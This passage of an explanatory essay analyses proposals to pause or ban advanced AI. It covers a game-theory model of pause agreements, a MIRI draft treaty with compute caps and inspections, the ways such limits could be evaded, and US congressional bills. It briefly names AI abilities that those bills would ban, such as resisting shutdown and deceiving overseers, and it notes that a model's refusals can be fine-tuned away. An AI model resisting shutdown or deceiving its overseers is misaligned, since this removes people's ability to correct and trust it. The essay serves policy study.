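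Agreement is harder when one country is ahead. Suppose the country ahead would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the country behind will join a pause only if C is at least 1.8. If C is 1, the country ahead pauses while the other races, an outcome called Subversion. China is currently behind, so a halt depends heavily on how much its leaders fear losing control.

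Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear is growing, and point to the AI safety institutes that several countries began to found in 2023. American policy has since moved the other way. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new AI models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Roussel and colleagues' model also treats a pause as careful development that ends with one country safely obtaining superintelligence. A ban lasting decades would give neither country superintelligence, so the model may understate the temptation to cheat.

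The model assumes only two players, which is its weakest assumption for a world of widely owned hardware. Roussel and colleagues defend this on the grounds that few countries have the chips and the experts, but they expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. If we extend their formula to ten equal players, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.76 to about 2.2, because each player starts with only a 10% chance of winning and so has less to lose by cheating. All ten would have to fear losing control that much, since a single player who didn't could restart the race. With thousands of owners of training clusters, a voluntary halt would be practically hopeless, and governments would have to enforce one.

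### What a draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written the text of a treaty to show how governments could do that. They admit that governments do not yet want one. Its main limits apply to the total number of calculations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Anyone may do it without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
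| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³, on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

Training the trillion-weight model described earlier takes 120 times as many calculations as the limit allows. Companies could keep selling the models they have, but they couldn't train successors with current methods.

The draft would also require every group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit within 120 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the chips' electricity use, and rerun some of the owner's jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because training requires chips to exchange much more data.

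Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines it needs. Countries outside the agreement could buy neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them.

A limit on calculations would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with fewer of them. The draft therefore bans research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and training spread across many sites, though it allows work on particular uses such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview them and track where they work.

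A country that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members could do the same to countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

### What the limits would mean at home and at a university

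Two green tinyboxes have 768 gigabytes of memory and about as much computing power as six H100s, so their owner could keep them. The five needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay just within the limit on computing power, at about 15 H100s, but their 1,920 gigabytes of memory would exceed the limit of 1,280. Scher and colleagues are right that the rule would affect very few private people, but it would stop someone from running the best open-weight model at home without inspectors. They suggest that owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, but that would remove much of the independence that people buy a tinybox for.

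Someone with 16 H100s could perform 10²² calculations in about a week, enough to train a model with one billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens. Reaching 10²⁴ would take two years. The owner of an Exabox would need permission to keep it outside a declared facility, and the ten-week training run described earlier would use three times the legal maximum.

Owners could still adapt existing models. They could fine-tune Kimi on up to 16 billion tokens without approval, far more than someone needs to train away its refusals. The agreement would therefore do little to stop criminals from misusing models that are already public.

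The limits would affect universities sooner than households. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster. Isambard-AI has about 340 times as many chips as the limit and could reach 10²² calculations in about half an hour. The University of Bristol could keep the machine where it is, but its researchers would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector to run anything for longer than that half hour.

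### Hidden chips, pooled machines and better methods

Inspectors could easily find the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

If 50 million H100-equivalents now exist and inspectors missed 1% of them, 500,000 would go uncounted, several times as many chips as OpenAI used to train Astra. Anyone breaking the halt would still have to bring those chips together and power them, which would make them easier to detect. If the chips were instead split into groups of 16, they would fill more than 31,000 sites.

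The draft lets countries demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but both the United States and China must agree to it. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, though refusing would look suspicious. Each country would also have its own spies and satellites.

A country could also openly expel the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could train the trillion-weight model in about five weeks, so other countries would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips, which might lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but decided that people would lose too many benefits. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, though the draft doesn't require them.

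Training over the internet could get around limits on large sites. Chips normally exchange their results after every small step of training. For a model with 72 billion weights, a full update is about 144 gigabytes and would take over three hours to send over a home connection that uploads at 100 megabits a second. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that separate groups of chips could take hundreds of steps on their own before combining their results. Others have since compressed the updates as well.

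In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² calculations. In early 2026, the Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using participants who joined over the internet. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, nearly half the draft's maximum. The participants used data-centre chips, so the result doesn't prove that households could do the same.

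Suppose 1,000 households with two green tinyboxes each pooled their machines and ran them at a tenth of a data centre's efficiency. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about seven weeks, but they would need 16 years to train the trillion-weight model, far too long to compete with the companies. The draft treats machines that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so pooling them would be illegal, and with 1,000 people involved somebody would probably report it.

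Better methods are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, someone could match the trillion-weight model within the legal maximum after about four and a half years. If the research ban slowed progress so that efficiency rose by only half each year, it would take nearly 12 years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most past gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If that continues, the limits would stay effective for longer. But a single discovery could make them fail much sooner. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone produced roughly two years' worth of progress.

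The draft's focus on training may also be out of date. It mainly restricts training because in 2025 existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that today's models can. Scher and colleagues warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control inference as well. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking AI to do, which is much more intrusive and harder to check than whether anyone is training it.

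### The bills in Congress

The strictest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban owning or funding such a system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

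The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which The Standard describes as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that wasn't already public. After that, the department would license developers and inspect models before release, and could order a dangerous one disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

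Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence while drafting their bill to ban it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, reported in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have permanently banned AGI, which some people think already exists.

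Even the later version could affect existing products, because it also bans systems with certain "precursor" abilities. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists these as substantially speeding up AI research, breaking into protected systems, resisting shutdown, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, improving themselves and deceiving their overseers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the banned abilities. That seems right, given the attack on Hugging Face and METR's findings at Anthropic. The sponsors would let developers keep working on a system to remove such abilities, but an AI that programs well will probably be good at AI research too.

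Company decision-makers, and people who don't work for an authorised company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the rules. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on 20 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so it would be illegal under the pause for a hobbyist to fine-tune the model at home, although the draft treaty would allow it.

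HK01 reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months if no other country followed.

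Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Gizmodo reports that it covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 14,000 H100s. Existing data centres could still train new models. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the bill would also let the Energy Department inspect sites and bar American companies from exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable rules.

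Controls on chips have support from both parties. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would oversee exports of advanced technology to "high-risk actors". The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Knowing where a chip is would help inspectors find hidden clusters, but they still wouldn't know what the chip was doing. Scher and colleagues think chips that can report this reliably, even when a foreign government tries to tamper with them, are two to five years away.

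### Who inspects and who keeps the large clusters

Under the draft treaty, today's owners would keep most of the hardware. Governments wouldn't have to take over data centres, so Google and Microsoft could still own theirs and rent out existing models. Small clusters might have to move into larger sites, which would concentrate the hardware a little more. But the biggest owners could no longer use it to train ever stronger models, so they would lose the advantage that most worries people who fear the power of a few companies.

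The United States and China would gain the most power. At first, they would be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and they could amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. Other countries could make recommendations and attend a conference every three years. American and Chinese inspectors would decide together whether a laboratory in India or Brazil could train a medium-sized model.

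Inspectors might also get less access to secret sites, such as military data centres, than to commercial ones, because governments would probably refuse to sign an agreement otherwise. But a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power at home would find the computers at those sites especially useful.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the system, and they propose several safeguards. Governments would define the inspectors' powers narrowly. Inspectors couldn't take data away from a site and would have to keep what they learned confidential. Governments would also have to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. The United States and China could each veto the technical staff's decisions.

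Most of these safeguards protect countries and companies better than individuals. Only governments can raise a dispute under the draft, so a wrongly accused researcher would have to rely on the courts at home. A country could also attack a suspected site before the council reviewed the evidence. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could block a finding against itself.

The research ban would restrict speech as well as machines, since it forbids people to teach or publish prohibited methods. The United States has had a similar rule for nuclear weapons since 1946. It makes some information secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works outside the government. Whether the rule violates the right to free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

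Scher and colleagues reply that continuing AI development would be worse for liberty, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if the alternative to a halt is a race between companies, but weaker if governments could supervise those companies without banning research or giving two countries a veto over everyone else.

A halt would also restrict liberty more if people evaded the research ban. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to provide the same protection. Inspectors would then have to keep track of powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and say it would be morally undesirable to try.
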